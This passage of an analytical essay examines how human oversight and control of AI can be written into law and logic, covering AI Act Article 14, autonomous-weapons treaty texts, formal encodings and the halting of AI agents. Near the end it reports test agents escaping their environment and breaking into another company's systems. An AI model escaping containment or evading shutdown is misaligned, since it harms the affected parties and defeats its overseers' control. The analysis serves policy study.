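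Article 14(1) requires only that people *can* oversee the system effectively. A more attentive person could do so at this console, so the requirement can be met even though the reflexive operator's oversight is ineffective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) measures the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and she reduces neither. The fault lies with her or her employer, but the law places most of its detailed requirements on the provider.

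The weapons texts may not cover an operator who must press *continue* before each strike. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, provisionally described lethal autonomous weapons as able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The interceptor arguably falls outside this description because her press counts as human intervention in every engagement. The weapon would then be exempt from a rule requiring judgment, even if she pressed *continue* without exercising any. The US directive avoids this problem by covering semi-autonomous weapons too.

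The US delegation added that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". It did not conclude that a person at a console must exercise judgment during every strike. A commander might exercise judgment when deciding what the weapon may attack, then let the weapon carry out that decision.

### Conditions fixed before use

A user who releases an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target, time or place of the attack, because something in the environment triggers it. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by a Stockholm research institute and the ICRC, recommend combining three kinds of control:

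- limits on the weapon itself, such as the types of target, the area, the duration and a means of deactivating it
- control of the environment, for example by keeping civilians out
- supervision, with the ability to intervene

In strategic logic, most of these measures change which actions a model contains. A limit on area or duration removes actions from the system, so outside the limit it can only hold fire. Clearing civilians from the area removes actions from "nature", which the logic can treat as another agent. Supervision gives the operator actions after the release.

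Suppose a commander can release a weapon at noon over a valley road, where it will strike any vehicle with a hot engine. A school bus uses the road at three o'clock every day. Releasing the weapon with a two-hour limit guarantees that it won't hit the bus, but releasing it with a six-hour limit does not. If the commander doesn't know the timetable, the two-hour limit still protects the bus, but he doesn't know that it does, so K<sub>cmd</sub>[cmd stit]G¬*bus struck* is false. If he closed the road, he would know the bus was safe even if he didn't know the timetable.

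There are two ways to write his advance control as a formula, and they answer different questions:

- ⟨⟨cmd⟩⟩G(*strike* → (*in valley* ∧ *before two*)): the commander has a strategy that keeps every strike within these limits.
- ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(*strike* → (*in valley* ∧ *before two*)): every strike will be within these limits, whatever anyone does.

The first is true before the mission if the weapon allows the commander to set such limits, even if he then sets wider ones. The second is true only once the limits are in force and nobody can lift them. An army buying the weapon should check the first, and whoever approves a particular mission should check the second. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people has the second form from the start, because it lets no commander set a wider limit.

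The knowledge requirement in the draft UN text is too strict if read literally. No commander can rule out every freak event, so requiring K<sub>cmd</sub>[cmd stit]G¬*excess* would forbid almost any weapon, autonomous or not. Boulanin and colleagues hold that the law requires "reasonable certainty" about an attack's effects. Broersen's probabilistic operator could express that, but the law does not specify what probability is reasonable.

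Control in advance is also limited because, whatever the weapon's settings, the commander at noon can't respond to what happens at one. The US requirement that a weapon end the engagement or request input is meant to help, but it depends on what the weapon can sense. If the bus comes two hours early, a heat sensor may not distinguish it from a tank. In that case, the weapon can't detect that the mission is off plan, so it doesn't request input.

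### A partial translation of the AI Act

*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) begins to translate the Act into logic that a computer can reason with. It uses Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool searches for proofs, and its Nitpick tool searches for models and counterexamples.

The first part covers several practices that Article 5 prohibits, such as manipulating people with subliminal techniques in ways that cause harm. Sledgehammer proved that the law prohibited an example system that met the conditions. When Lawniczak left out some of the facts, Nitpick found a counterexample, as it should have.

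The second part concerns duties that arise when someone breaks another duty. A provider must ensure that its high-risk system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the provider must take corrective action and tell others about the problem. Standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, can become inconsistent in such cases, and then any statement can be derived. Lawniczak therefore used a logic in which obligations depend on circumstances. The tools derived a duty to inform the authorities from a system's failure to comply. Lawniczak also checked whether the provider was obliged to kill everyone, and Nitpick found a counterexample, which showed that this obligation did not follow.

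These results are correct but modest, since the conclusions follow in a step or two from rules written by hand. The encoding also simplifies the law. Article 20 requires a provider to correct a system when the provider *considers*, or has reason to consider, that it does not comply, while the encoded rule requires correction whenever the system does not comply. A provider that left a non-compliant system uncorrected because it had no reason to suspect a fault would breach the encoded rule but not Article 20.

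Representing agents was harder. Lawniczak first encoded van Berkel and Lyon's full stit logic with time and obligation. Sledgehammer proved most of its axioms and the tools refuted none, but Nitpick could not find a model in which all the assumptions hold together. This is probably because every moment must have a later one, so the logic has only infinite models, and current tools look for finite ones.

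The alternative was to add a simpler "sees to it that" operator to the logic of obligation, with the single axiom that whatever an agent sees to is true. Lawniczak tried two versions. The more flexible one allows duties for groups of agents that share a feature, but Nitpick could find a model for it only with one possible world, compared with up to two for the other version.

One axiom is enough to record whose duty something is, but it is too weak for Article 14 because it still holds if we read "the operator sees to it that φ" as "φ is true". On that reading, ◊[o stit]¬*p* means only that a strike might not occur, so an operator with a disconnected button would count as able to prevent one. Excluding this reading requires a model of the operator's choices and the rules that govern them, such as independence. Even the simple console has four possible worlds, and Nitpick could handle only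 two in the better version.

These first experiments do not cover beliefs, time, exceptions or vague terms, and the published examples concern prohibitions and duties of providers and importers, not human oversight. Article 14 involves knowledge, time and ability together, so software that can reason about whether a product complies with it is still some way off.

### Can Article 14 work for AI agents?

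An *AI agent* pursues a goal through many actions, often using other software, with little supervision. Many such agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, so Article 14 does not apply to them. Where it does apply, Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that providers can meet it. They argue that the powers it lists presuppose that overseers can follow the agent's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. Agents may work faster than any human can read. Designers must specify the trigger for an automatic shutdown in advance, which is difficult for situations nobody has foreseen. Rolling an agent back requires a safe earlier state, and some actions are irreversible.

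The last difficulty shows up in the formula for clause (e), ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨o⟩⟩X(*halted* ∧ *safe*). Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's records to a new computer and has deleted some of the old files before finishing the new copies. If the operator stops it at that moment, those records are lost. *Halted* is true but *safe* is false, so the formula fails even though the stop button works. Redesigning the task so that the agent deletes nothing until the copies are complete would fix this. That seems feasible for a fixed task like this one, but much less so for an agent that plans its own steps.

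Perez adds that several organisations may share control of an agent, in which case stopping it in one place leaves it running in another. In coalition logic, [C]*halted* means that the organisations in coalition C can stop the agent together, although here none of them can do so alone. A "stop button" clause suits a system with one overseer, but it does not require these organisations to coordinate.

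The organisation that can stop an agent may not be the one responsible for overseeing it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Perez's evidence suggests that people rarely stop AI systems that are causing harm. Two language models coded about 1,400 reports of harm from AI, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked someone with the legal authority to order it, while cases involving agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity. The reports probably understate how often stops succeed, since a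 system halted in time may cause no harm to report. Of the forty laws and other instruments that Perez surveyed, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully settled how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may restart.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives a more optimistic account, proposing a kind of oversight that it describes as arguably in line with Article 14. A person sets an agent's *normative agenda* beforehand, which contains rules, constraints and values, as well as the conditions under which the agent must refer a matter to her. She later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. In the paper's example, an agent handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while checking only general patterns would miss a breach of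 confidence in a single reply.

Formally, the agenda resembles the commander's limits, and the referral conditions resemble the US rule about ending an engagement or asking for input. Some rules, such as "Never send unpublished results to journalists", translate well because they remove an action from those available to the agent, but no list of forbidden actions captures "Protect the group's reputation". The paper also distinguishes four places where oversight can fail: the specification of the agenda, its translation for the machine, the machine's compliance, and the later inspection. A formula can test whether the machine complied with a rule, but not whether the rule expressed what the person cared about.

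Advance oversight therefore seems a reasonable way to meet clause (a), and perhaps (d) for matters the agent refers to the overseer. It doesn't replace clause (e), because a rule written in advance gives the overseer no way to halt the agent later. A provider can probably satisfy the whole list for agents with a narrow task and reversible actions. For other agents, a provider might be able to argue that the qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" means less is required. If regulators accept that argument, the agents that are hardest to stop will face the weakest requirement.

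### Is vague wording worth its price?

Negotiators have a practical reason to prefer vague words, since consensus may be impossible without them. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that the experts were still arguing over the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in September 2025. A year later they agreed on a text that requires control and judgment. Türkiye accepted it but said, according to a UN transcript, that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control of a weapon in every phase of its use. If the text had used a formula instead, Türkiye or another state might well have blocked the report.

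Vague rules also last longer. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* says public policies are usually general because they have to suit changing circumstances and because policymakers leave technical matters to specialists. Someone writing a rule about abort buttons in 2012 would not have anticipated AI agents, but a rule from that year about "judgment" still applies to them in some sense.

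The drawback is that nobody can test compliance. A rule requiring "human control" permits both designs of the two-operator console, including the one that gives neither operator a veto. It might also permit an arming key with no abort button. An inspector could not cite any wording that rules out one of these designs, and a manufacturer could not use the rule to identify the safest one.

The compromise has also achieved little. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews, but states at the review conference a month later could not agree to negotiate binding rules. The vague text kept the talks going, which has some value, but states that oppose binding rules gave up very little by accepting it.

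Vagueness does less harm when another body has to fill in the details. Under the AI Act, European standards bodies are doing this by writing technical standards for high-risk systems. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most members of the relevant committee come from industry, and that the accuracy standard describes how to measure accuracy without saying how accurate a system must be. If the oversight standard also leaves the requirements open, providers will choose their own deadlines and their own definition of a safe state.

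Exact wording also has a drawback, because once a formula is law, a manufacturer can satisfy it while defeating its purpose, for instance by installing a reliable abort button in front of an operator who has no time to look up. A treaty that includes ◊K<sub>o</sub>[o stit]¬*p* should therefore not rely on the formula alone.

A treaty could instead keep the word "control" and require each state to say how it interprets the word for each weapon. The state would have to name the person who has control, the outcome she controls, whether she can cause it or only prevent it, what she must know, and how many seconds she has. States could give different answers, so they would not need to agree on a definition first. Inspectors could test each answer, and other states could object to weak ones. The expert group has until 2028 to consider a requirement like this. Governments that value their freedom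 to interpret "control" may resist having to publish their interpretations.
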